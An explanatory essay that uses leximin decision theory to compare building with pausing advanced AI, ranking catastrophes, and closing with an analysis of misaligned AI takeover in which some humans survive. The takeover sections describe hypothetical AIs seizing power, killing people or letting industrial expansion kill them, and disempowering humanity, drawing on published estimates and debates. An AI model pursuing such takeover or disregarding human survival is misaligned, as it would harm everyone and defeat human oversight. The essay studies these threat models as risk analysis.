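# Second-Worst Outcomes of Building and of Pausing Advanced AI

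## How leximin compares building with pausing when both risk extinction

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can do all cognitive work as well as people can, and then better. Some researchers want governments to stop them, at least for a time, because they think such systems could kill everyone. Stopping has dangers too. Leximin is a rule from decision theory, the study of how to choose among options with uncertain results, for cases in which nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on those results. It compares the worst possible outcome of each option and selects the option whose worst outcome is less bad. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, it compares the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. Humanity could die out whether it builds advanced AI or pauses, so the worst outcomes tie and the choice depends on the second-worst.

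### How each option could end in extinction

Building means continuing to develop AI up to and beyond human ability in all cognitive work, without a deliberate halt. Pausing means an enforced halt, of fixed or open length, to the development of AI more capable than today's. Extinction means the death of every human being, with no human descendants. A catastrophe is not extinction if a few thousand people survive and later rebuild.

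*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for one such pause. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states in halting progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The coalition would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, require approval for runs above $10^{22}$, restrict research that makes AI more capable, and forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a high-end AI chip) outside monitored facilities.

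The danger in building is misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Scher and colleagues describe two ways such systems could cause human extinction once they are powerful enough to disempower humanity. They might kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from making rival AIs, or people might die as a side effect of the systems pursuing goals that give no particular weight to human survival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats loss of control to misaligned AI as the central danger in a list that includes great-power war and catastrophic misuse. Scher and colleagues interpret surveys as showing that many experts put the chance that future AI causes extinction at around 10%.

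Extinction is also possible under a pause. It could come from a disaster unrelated to advanced AI, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Most of these are unlikely to kill literally everyone, but under a worst-case rule it matters only whether they could. It could also come from an AI project that escapes the halt, since a pause would not save anyone if a hidden team built a misaligned superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a deal between those two countries without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They therefore insist that a halt cover every country, and they discuss inspections, chip tracking and whistleblowers in detail. Enforcement also gets harder with time, because better algorithms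 let developers get more capability from the same chips.

So extinction is a possible outcome of both building and pausing. It may not be equally likely under both, and Scher and colleagues clearly think that racing ahead is the greater risk, but a worst-case rule does not take likelihood into account.

### Maximin and the tie

Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Write $w(c, s)$ for how well things turn out if people choose option $c$ and the world is in state $s$. A "state" is a full answer to whatever the chooser does not know, such as whether advanced AI can be made safe. In the notation of *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), maximin solves

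$$\max_{c}\ \min_{s}\ w(c, s).$$

Maximin selects the option whose lowest value across all states is highest. The same paper contrasts it with two other rules. Maximizing expected welfare requires a probability for every state, which maximin does not. Minimax regret uses the gap between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same state, while maximin uses only each option's own lowest value.

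If extinction has a value of 0, the lowest value for both building and pausing is 0, so maximin ranks them equally. It would do so even if a pause cut the risk of extinction from one in ten to one in a billion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same problem in the precautionary principle, under which regulators should guard against serious harms even when the evidence is uncertain. If every option could lead to catastrophe, the principle can't choose among them. It "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", he wrote in *The Paralyzing Principle*, a Cato Institute article.

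Leximin is the obvious way to compare two options that both risk extinction. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, gives the usual short definition: among the options with the best worst case, choose the one with the best second-worst case, and so on. But "second-worst" could mean either the second-worst outcome that an option might have or the outcome in the second-worst state of the world. Decision theorists have worked out both readings, which can lead to different choices.

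### The set form: list each outcome once

*An Axiomatic Characterization of the Lexicographic Maximin Extension of an Ordering* (Pattanaik and Peleg 1984, *Social Choice and Welfare*) is the standard treatment of the first reading. It treats each option as a set of possible outcomes, in which each outcome appears once, however many paths lead to it. Two options are compared by listing their outcomes from worst to best and finding the first position where the lists differ. The option with the better outcome at that position ranks higher.

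Suppose building could lead to outcomes {0, 2, 9} and pausing to {0, 3, 5}, where 0 is extinction, 2 and 3 are bad futures that people survive, and 5 and 9 are good ones. The worst outcomes tie at 0, so leximin compares the second-worst. Pausing has 3 and building has 2, so leximin ranks pausing higher, and the 9 and the 5 don't affect the result.

Raising the 9 to 9,000 would not change the result, and neither would lowering the 3 to 2.001, because leximin uses only the order of the numbers. This is the rule's most controversial feature, since it means that a slightly less bad second-worst outcome outweighs any improvement in the good outcomes.

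When one list is shorter than the other, Pattanaik and Peleg pad it with a value below every real outcome. If the five outcomes in the example are numbered from 1 (extinction) to 5 (the best), with 0 for an empty place, building becomes (1, 2, 5, 0, 0) and pausing becomes (1, 3, 4, 0, 0). An option that could lead only to extinction or to the first bad future would be (1, 2, 0, 0, 0), and it would rank below building because its third entry is 0 rather than 5. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) state the convention without padding. They strike out matching outcomes from the bottom up, and if only one list has outcomes left, that list ranks higher. Whatever remains on it must be better than everything struck out, so the longer list offers an extra chance of a better outcome.

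The convention matters for a well-known position in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from which Scher and colleagues start. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Anyone who accepts this without reservation should write building's list as {0}. Pausing then wins if it could lead to any outcome better than extinction, so there is no need to ask how bad life under a pause would be.

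The case for setting extinction aside and moving up the list rests on Pattanaik and Peleg's proof that anyone who accepts a few conditions must use this procedure. One of those conditions, which Barberà and colleagues call bottom independence, bears directly on AI. Under this condition, if one set of outcomes is better than another, it stays better when an outcome worse than anything in either set is added to both. For example, suppose pausing without extinction, {3, 5}, is better than building without extinction, {2, 9}. Pausing then remains better after extinction, scored 0, is added to both sets. Someone who rejects bottom independence has no reason to use the second-worst outcome as a tie-breaker.

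Leximin has at least one serious rival, the "minmax" ordering, which Barberà and colleagues also describe. It breaks a tie on the worst outcome by comparing the best outcomes, so in the example building would win, 9 against 5. The case for minmax rests on a broader independence condition, under which adding the same outcome to two sets, good or bad, never reverses their ranking. Leximin fails this condition: {0, 3} beats {0}, but when 5 is added to both, {0, 3, 5} loses to {0, 5}. Given a weak and very plausible further condition, an ordering that satisfies independence can depend only on the best and worst outcomes in each set, not on the second-worst. Still, minmax reflects an odd attitude to risk, because it considers only the worst outcome until there is a tie and then only the best, whereas leximin at least stays pessimistic by moving to the next-worst outcome.

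### The state form: one outcome for every state of the world

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, worked with the other reading. An option assigns an outcome to every state of the world. The chooser sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best, repeats included, and compares them place by place. Take three states:

| | A disaster kills everyone, with or without advanced AI | Advanced AI cannot be made safe | Advanced AI can be made safe |
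|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Pausing | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Listed from worst to best, the outcomes are (0, 0, 9) for building and (0, 3, 5) for pausing, where 0 is extinction. The worst outcomes tie, so leximin compares the second-worst. Building's second-worst outcome is also extinction, while pausing's is 3, so pausing ranks higher.

The set form reverses the ranking for the same table. Building's outcomes collapse to {0, 9}, while pausing's are {0, 3, 5}. Both have a worst outcome of 0, but building ranks higher because its second-worst outcome is 9 and pausing's is 3.

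The reversal happens because, in the state form, the option with fewer extinction states wins, however good or bad the outcomes with survivors are. The number of extinction states depends on how finely someone has divided up the possibilities. Suppose there are two states. In the first, advanced AI cannot be made safe, so building yields 0 and pausing yields 3. In the second, AI can be made safe and only advanced AI could avert a coming disaster, so building yields 9 and pausing yields 0. Sorted from worst to best, building gives (0, 9) and pausing gives (0, 3), so building wins. If we split the first state in two, according to whether the AI kills people deliberately or as a side effect, the world is the same, but building now gives (0, 0, 9) and pausing gives (0, 3, 3), so pausing wins.

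Maskin discusses a condition that rules this out, "deletion of repetitious states", which he says captures the idea of complete ignorance better than any other property on his list. His axioms for ordinary maximin include the condition, but his axioms for leximin cannot include it in full, as the example shows. Pattanaik and Peleg illustrate the practical problem with a farmer who faces anywhere from 5 to 40 inches of rain in a season. They consider it somewhat arbitrary to sort that range into "adequate", "excessive" and "inadequate", and the future of AI is much harder to partition.

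The following sections therefore use the set form to compare building and pausing. In the set form, the second-worst outcome is always something other than extinction. In the state form, the second-worst outcome may also be extinction, and so may the third-worst.

The set form leaves out the states, though, and with them some good reasons for choosing an option. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) ranks decision models by how much information they need. The set form belongs to the kind that needs the least, in which the chooser knows what could happen under each option but not in which states. Pattanaik and Peleg give the example of one action that yields (0, 0, 2) across three states and another that yields (2, 0, 2). The second is better in one state and never worse, yet both reduce to {0, 2} and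 tie. Similarly, a pause that ruled out extinction by misaligned AI and left only the asteroid would get no credit for it. Anyone who thinks this is the main merit of a pause has a fair complaint against the set form.

The table above also makes building look better than it should, because it omits futures in which building goes badly but people survive. A longer list would include several, and some might be worse than extinction, in which case they would come first in the ordering from worst to best. With these included, building's second-worst outcome is no longer a 9.

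### Why anyone would use a worst-case rule

The usual defense of maximin comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. As Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Rawls thought maximin reasonable when the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little for gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and faces outcomes under the other options that "one can hardly accept". The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the intuition with a choice between two gambles. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, the second gamble seems sensible.

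It is unclear whether AI meets the first condition. People have estimated the risk, as with the 10% above, but Sunstein suggests that there is no basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that AI does horrific harm within fifty years. He also thinks that total ignorance is rare and that regulators can often put bounds on a probability. A person who trusts such a range for extinction, and believes that it is clearly higher for building than for pausing, has information that leximin ignores and would do better with a rule that uses it.

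Sunstein's main objection is that a worst-case rule can give up too much. In *Maximin* (2020), he called it "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, though he allowed that it becomes attractive under certain conditions. In the later article, he argues that avoiding the worst case can be very expensive, create new risks, and forgo large benefits or even "miracles". Eliminating the worst cases of AI, for example, would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He compares an option that ranges from −5 to 10 with another that ranges from −6 to 15. Maximin picks the first, which seems a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 matters a lot. The same objection applies to leximin at the second place, where it ranked a 3 above a 2 without counting a possible 9,000.

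The best reply comes from the economist David Kelsey, whom Sunstein quotes. The complaint that leximin gives up a large gain for a small one makes sense only if the sizes of gains are meaningful, and they are not if the chooser can only rank the outcomes. This is correct, but it protects leximin only for people who cannot say more than which future is worse, and Sunstein thinks that decision makers often can. Most people would probably say that the gap between extinction and a poor but free society is bigger than the gap between two degrees of poverty. That judgment goes beyond a ranking, so to defend leximin they would have to explain why the size of the good outcomes should not count too.

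In Gardiner's example, the worst outcome of the cautious gamble is a slap on the wrist, whereas pausing AI could still end in extinction. The Rawlsian argument therefore does not automatically extend to second-worst outcomes. Using leximin here requires arguing that, among the futures with survivors, the second-worst outcome of one option is still hard to accept, that the other option avoids anything as bad, and that choosing that other option gives up only modest gains.

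The comparison also depends on which outcomes are included. Leximin gives remote and likely outcomes the same standing, so adding one far-fetched catastrophe to one side can decide the result. Gardiner's answer is to count only "realistic" outcomes and credible threats. Some such filter seems unavoidable, but it reintroduces probability because, as Sunstein points out, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires a judgment about how likely it is.

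## What makes one catastrophe worse than another

Comparing second-worst outcomes with leximin requires first ranking the outcomes, and the ranking depends on what makes a catastrophe bad. Two people who agree on every fact about a nuclear war and a world dictatorship can still disagree about which is worse.

### Four standards of badness

One standard is how many people now alive would die. It fits a person-affecting view of ethics, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. People who are never born can't miss out on anything, so on this view extinction is bad mainly because it kills the eight billion people alive today. Starting from a similar view, Matthew Barnett concludes in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that extinction would not be far worse than the deaths those people already face over the next several decades, unless someone finds a way to extend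 life radically. By that reckoning, a future in which medicine stalls is nearly as bad for people alive today as extinction.

Death counts leave out what happens to survivors. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on extreme political and religious movements, gives the example of North Korea, whose regime has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades. But most of the country's 26 million people live in misery, nearly half don't get enough to eat, and the state tortures people in camps. The quality of survivors' lives matters most on suffering-focused views, which put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness. The philosopher Simon Knutsson quotes a Swedish author who saw no great difference between 10 and 100 perfectly happy generations after ours, but a considerable difference between 10 and 100 unhappy ones.

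How long a harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it also matter, more as a multiplier on the other standards than as a separate view of what is bad. These factors can outweigh everything else for someone who counts later generations, but they make little difference to someone who counts only people now alive, because nearly all of those people will be dead in a century.

The remaining standard is the value lost from the long-run future. It comes from total utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species. In that case, nearly everyone who could ever live has not been born yet, and the deaths of the eight billion people alive today would be a small part of the loss from extinction.

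### A war that ends and a dictatorship that doesn't

Suppose a war kills half of humanity, leaves the survivors in hardship for 30 years, and sets civilization back for two centuries before it recovers completely. Suppose a permanent world dictatorship instead kills ten million people on its way to power, leaves everyone else in hardship for the rest of their lives (40 years on average), and makes every later life half as good as it would have been. With these made-up numbers, the war is worse for people alive at the time, but the dictatorship is worse overall if humanity has a million years ahead of it.

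| Standard | War, then recovery | Permanent dictatorship | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among people now alive | 4 billion | 10 million | War |
| Years of hardship for survivors now alive | 120 billion | 320 billion | Dictatorship |
| How long the harm lasts | 200 years | As long as humanity does | Dictatorship |
| Long-run value lost | At most 0.02% | About 50% | Dictatorship |

The war is worse only in its death count, which is 400 times as high. It is less bad in the long run, and that result is just as hard to overturn. Even if recovery took 10,000 years rather than 200, humanity would lose only 1% of its future.

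The result for hardship is much weaker. It treats all hardship alike, but someone with a suffering-focused view would care most about the worst hardship, and starving in a ruined city is probably worse than living without free speech. By that measure, a war followed by famine could be worse than a dictatorship whose subjects are well fed, at least before counting the suffering of later generations.

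Most people accept more than one of these standards, so they also need a way to weigh them against each other, which leximin doesn't provide. Two people who disagree about whether the war or the dictatorship is worse can both apply leximin correctly and make opposite choices.

### Classes of existential catastrophe

The best-known classifications of such disasters come from Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under both classifications, the dictatorship would belong in the same category as extinction, but the war would not.

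In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes four classes of existential catastrophe based on technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilization has most of the capabilities it could ever have. Human extinction means humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Permanent stagnation means it survives but never reaches maturity. Flawed realization means it reaches maturity in a way that is irreparably bad, and subsequent ruination means it reaches maturity in good shape but then destroys its prospects. A permanent dictatorship counts as stagnation if it freezes technology and as flawed realization if it doesn't.

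In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. A collapse might leave people foraging forever in a ruined environment. A dystopia is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". According to an entry on the EA Forum, Ord classifies dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them. A dictatorship that only some people want is an "enforced" dystopia.

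A regime can be "unrecoverable" even if it eventually ends. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, quotes a passage in which Ord judges such a regime by humanity's prospects after it ends. The regime was an existential catastrophe if humanity is then much more likely to slide into collapse or extinction than to flourish, but only a "dark age" if all of humanity's chances of success are still open. By this test, the war with full recovery is clearly not an existential catastrophe, and a thousand-year dictatorship might not be one either.

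Neither author ranks the classes against each other, because the classes serve a different purpose. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains the approach as using extinction for a benchmark: an existential catastrophe is any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. One definition that Greaves considers is the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, where that value is whatever an immediate and painless extinction would destroy. In symbols, the fraction lost is

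$$f = \frac{V_{\text{no catastrophe}} - V_{\text{outcome}}}{V_{\text{no catastrophe}} - V_{\text{extinction}}}.$$

Painless extinction has $f = 1$. A bleak future that is still better than nothing has $f$ slightly below 1, and a future worse than extinction has $f$ above 1. All three count as existential catastrophes.

Grouping extinction with dystopia is good enough for deciding how much effort to put into prevention. If a good future is worth 100, a dystopia 2 and extinction 0, then preventing either disaster saves at least 98, and the difference between them hardly matters. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) similarly groups human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as "roughly zero-value" futures. But leximin uses only the order of outcomes, so whoever applies it has to decide whether the dystopia is better than extinction, equally bad or worse, and the classifications don't settle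 that.

### Whether anything is worse than extinction

80,000 Hours thinks that a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. The argument that it could be worse is that extinction, however terrible the dying, leaves no one to suffer afterwards, whereas some lives contain so much pain that they are worse than no life. A future with enough of these lives, and too few good ones to make up for them, would be worse than an empty world. The argument also depends on there being some reason to think such a future could happen.

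One reason a catastrophe can be worse than another is that some people want others to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever. In separate questions, the same respondents said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved unbearable pain and that it should last forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% gave all three answers.

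Answers to a survey about hell are weak evidence of what people would do with real power, but one ruler with advanced AI might be enough to inflict that kind of suffering. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that humans are more likely than AI systems to do evil out of sadism or revenge. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility that a regime ruling simulated minds could reset the simulation to an earlier point whenever it was about to lose control.

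People disagree about how many good lives could make up for suffering like this. Andreas Mogensen's *The weight of suffering* (2022) examines an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being could make up for it. The argument assumes, roughly, that some populations in agony are worse than any number of people whose lives are just short of worth living. It also assumes that adding happy people makes the world worse if enough people with lives not worth living are added with them.

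For any number of happy people, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. The population in agony is worse than those slightly bad lives, so it also outweighs the happy people, however many there are. Mogensen asks whether to accept this conclusion. One reason to hesitate is that it could rank today's world, which contains some people in agony, below an empty one.

Oppression alone probably isn't worse than extinction. Greaves describes the standard totalitarian case as one in which most people live with very low welfare, but low welfare can still be positive. Most people in the worst regimes of the last century wanted to go on living. A total utilitarian should therefore consider a merely bleak dictatorship better than extinction.

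The suffering would also probably not be endless. Discussing the economist Bryan Caplan's warnings about totalitarianism, 80,000 Hours thinks that most long-lasting regimes would not last forever. Greaves adds that nobody living shortly after a takeover could be certain that it was permanent. If ten thousand years of tyranny were followed by a million good years, survival would be worth it to anyone who thinks later happiness can compensate for earlier suffering. Someone persuaded by the argument about agony would deny that it can.

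Another objection is that this line of thought makes extinction something to hope for. This worry is most serious for people who accept the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. On that view, any future with some misery looks worse than no future. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his own paper arguing that the Asymmetry does not support anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children.

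None of these objections shows that every future with survivors is better than extinction. Unless we count only deaths, endless agony for millions of people, with little good to offset it, seems worse than extinction. So the worst outcomes of building and pausing may not be equally bad, as they would be if both were extinction.

If endless agony scores −5 and only building could lead to it, the lists might be {−5, 0, 2, 9} for building and {0, 3, 5} for pausing, and pausing wins at the first comparison. If both options could lead to endless agony, they tie at −5 and then at 0, the score for extinction, which is now the second-worst outcome of each. The choice then depends on the 2 and the 3, just as it would if neither list included −5, so bottom independence is satisfied.

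A pause might not rule out this agony, because a hidden AI project that broke the halt could also cause it. But if building's worst outcome were a −8 and pausing's a −5, that difference would settle the choice.

### Whether AI successors would make extinction less bad

Human extinction might also cover several different outcomes. AI systems that killed everyone might go on to build a civilization, whereas an asteroid would leave none behind. Greaves writes that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Even AIs without feelings might create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

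Barnett argues that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer human survival to a civilization of misaligned AIs. Total utilitarians count welfare wherever it occurs, so their preference depends on whether the AIs would be conscious and whether they would fill the universe with good lives. Barnett points to the common belief that octopuses and humans are both conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. If consciousness evolved more than once, it may not be rare.

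AIs would not have to do much to create more good lives than humans would. Few humans are total utilitarians, many would rather preserve nature than replace it with something happier, and Barnett expects them to spend most of their wealth on themselves. AIs trained on human writing would share many human moral concepts and could be more utilitarian than people. A later Forethought essay goes further and makes a case for deliberately handing control to AIs that reflect on their values, because locking in something like current human values would probably lose almost all the value the future could have.

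Several people replied to Barnett on utilitarian grounds. One said that human survival keeps options open, since people could still hand the future to AIs later if that turned out to be best. Barnett answered that this helps only if human values are especially good in some way. Ryan Greenblatt argued that selfishness would affect humans and AIs alike, so the comparison depends on those who deliberately try to create value. He expects thoughtful humans to agree with him more than AIs would.

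Rohin Shah put a similar thought into numbers. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, of which utilitarianism is one, and humans hold a thousand of them in equal shares, including utilitarianism. AIs that serve human values would then give utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. Suppose misaligned AIs instead hold $S$ sets of values drawn at random. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is $S$ in a million, and its share if it is among them is $1/S$, so its expected weight is

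$$\frac{S}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{S} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000},$$

or a thousand times less. Barnett objected that new generations of humans change their values too, and that utilitarianism did not really exist as a cultural force 500 years ago. Shah replied that he has much more background in common with future humans than with misaligned AIs.

The random draw is the weak point of Shah's model, because training on human text would make AI values more like human ones. That narrows the gap but doesn't show that AI values would be better, so a total utilitarian still seems to have some reason to prefer human control.

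Other critics reject total utilitarianism itself. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) agrees that the theory can favor replacing people with happier AIs and treats this as a reason to abandon it. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts very gradual change that each generation endorses, but not replacement by AI. Someone who values humanity this way has little reason to consider extinction less bad because machines flourish afterwards.

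A total utilitarian who agrees with Barnett should still expect building and pausing to tie at extinction. Barnett's claim is about the expected value of misaligned AIs, while leximin depends on the worst they could do. They might kill everyone and then fill the universe with unconscious machinery, which for a total utilitarian is worth no more than a dead planet, so building and pausing can both still end in a world without value. Barnett's claim does change the upper part of building's list of outcomes, where the total utilitarian has to add a future without humans that may be better than many of the futures with them.

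## Misaligned AI takes control and people survive

Misaligned AI systems might take control and leave some or all people alive. This is an obvious candidate for the second-worst outcome of building advanced AI. How bad it would be depends on how much power the AIs hold and what they do with it.

### Three situations called partial takeover

Some people use "partial takeover" for a world in which AI systems hold all the power but let humans live. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 estimate of deaths from AI takeover, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, concerns AIs with this much power. He defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power when they egregiously defy their developers' intentions and no human group controls them. He excludes AIs that gained their power by trading with people and largely kept their side of the deals.

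Others mean that AIs hold only part of the world's power. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AIs build a civilization across the rest of the Milky Way. This might happen if the AIs cared a little about human freedom, or if people had weapons so destructive that taking Earth wasn't worth the risk.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that can either trade with people or steal from them. It trades as long as they can credibly punish theft. Once they can't, it takes some but not all of what they produce, and they can still make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough to live on. This bargaining power depends on the AI wanting things people make, so they would lose it if machines could make those things more cheaply.

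People could also lose their influence without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all the work, competition will push companies and governments to use it. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some states funded mainly by oil.

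Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people become more dependent on a state that has less need of them. Solving misalignment would not prevent these problems, since they could all happen even if every AI did what its owner asked.

### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes between power over others, the ability to make them do things, and power to do things, such as finding food and shelter, making friends and living a meaningful life. He uses the distinction to define three kinds of loss. Domination means AIs have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves. Disenfranchisement means humanity has no say in where civilization goes.

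| | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs hold all the power | Yes, even if they never use it | Depends on what the AIs want | Complete |
| AIs hold part of the power | Not necessarily | Probably not, if people keep enough resources | Everywhere outside the human part |
| People lose influence gradually | By institutions that no longer need them | Perhaps later | Grows over time |

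Disenfranchisement is the only loss that occurs in all three situations. Disenfranchised people can still live pleasant lives, so how bad it is to survive under AI depends mostly on the other two losses.

Forced labor would probably not last long. Bales points out that an AI gains from controlling people only in a "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower them but still needs their work or fears their resistance. A much stronger AI would have little need for human workers. It might still take the land and energy people need, particularly if its goals were so broad that more resources always helped. Bales considers the arguments for expecting such goals speculative.

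### How many people would die

Greenblatt sees three ways a takeover could kill people. Killing them might help the AIs win or keep power. The AIs might then expand their industry so fast that they boil the oceans or use up the biosphere. Or they might actively want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them.

Industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs had no reason to prevent it, but Greenblatt thinks they could keep people alive using a tiny share of their resources. Doing so, perhaps in shelters, would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. The AIs could eventually use resources far beyond the solar system, and the delay would reduce that total by well under a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might reduce it by a trillionth.

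Since keeping people alive would take so little, a very weak motive could be enough. Training might give AIs a slight concern for people. AIs might also expect a reward for sparing people from someone else who cares about humans, such as aliens they meet later. Here Greenblatt includes "acausal" trade, in which parties that can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices.

A weak motive to protect people could still fail to save them. An impatient AI might see a month's delay as a major loss. Several AIs might be racing each other for resources, so that any AI that stopped to protect people would lose a large share. An AI might also never get around to protecting people, as human organizations rarely do well at tiny priorities unrelated to their main work. A weak motive would do little to stop an AI that needed to kill people to win, or that wanted them dead.

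Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AIs would have weak motives to keep people alive and a 20% chance that these motives, if they exist, would be insufficient. This gives about a 70% chance that weak motives would save people from industrial expansion ($0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$). The odds of survival are a little better than that because some AIs might care a lot about people or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

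An active wish to kill or alter people adds a 4% chance of extinction. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing them all. These chances of extinction come to about 23%, close to the total of roughly 25% that he gives. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected share of humanity that dies is therefore

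$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51,$$

or about half.

These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort". In an earlier comment, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover and a two-thirds chance that, in that case, they would kill everyone, which made extinction about 33% likely. He later lowered these figures. The estimate is most useful for showing which assumptions matter, and the 85% matters most.

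### Whether an AI would spare anyone

Greenblatt agrees with his critics that an AI with no reason at all to keep people alive would kill them. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), gives several reasons why it would. The AI could use the energy in the biosphere. If the AI enclosed the sun to capture its light, Earth would freeze. Survivors might also build a second superintelligence, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

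An AI might not spare people even though doing so would take very little of its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI would give up only 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's output to keep Earth lit. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it.

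This is a good answer to anyone who argues only that keeping people alive would take few resources, but Greenblatt also assumes the AI has some motive to do it. Replying to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and that war between AIs is a more likely cause than complete indifference to people.

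Greenblatt's argument also depends on what caring "a little" means. One commenter on his notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it uses. Such an AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to save 8 billion people. But if saving them meant a month's delay that put a single galaxy of 100 billion stars out of reach, it would let everyone die. Greenblatt's argument works only if the AI would give up a small fraction of its resources, however vast they were. Some people care about things in this way, but nobody knows whether AIs would.

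The same commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little about people at no more than 10–15%. If that figure replaces Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that weak motives exist and are sufficient falls from about 70% to about 10%, and industrial expansion would kill most or all people in the great majority of takeovers. The commenter thinks that if training had made an AI care about people in the right way, it would probably not have taken over.

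In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might well have some preference involving humans, but that very few such preferences are best satisfied by people who are free and happy. They add that the AI's other preferences would distort this one. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might still alter them, just as humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites.

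I find this argument more persuasive about survivors' quality of life than about whether anyone would survive. Keeping people alive is much easier than making them flourish, so an AI that failed to make people flourish could still keep them alive. However, Greenblatt's 85% relies on kindness as well as on aliens and acausal trade, and there is little evidence about either of the last two. The chance of extinction after a takeover could easily be much higher than 25%.

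Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call this outcome "overwhelmingly more likely" but add that their book's title isn't meant to express complete confidence. A takeover with survivors therefore remains a possible second-worst outcome of building advanced AI, unless it is too unlikely to count as realistic. If survival is ruled out, the second-worst outcome would have to be something else, such as a small group of people seizing power with AI.

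### How the survivors might live

In the mildest of these outcomes, people lose control of the future but little else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats this as a likely result of current AI development. With advanced technology, giving people a high standard of living would take little matter and computing power, so AIs with only slight goodwill might do it.

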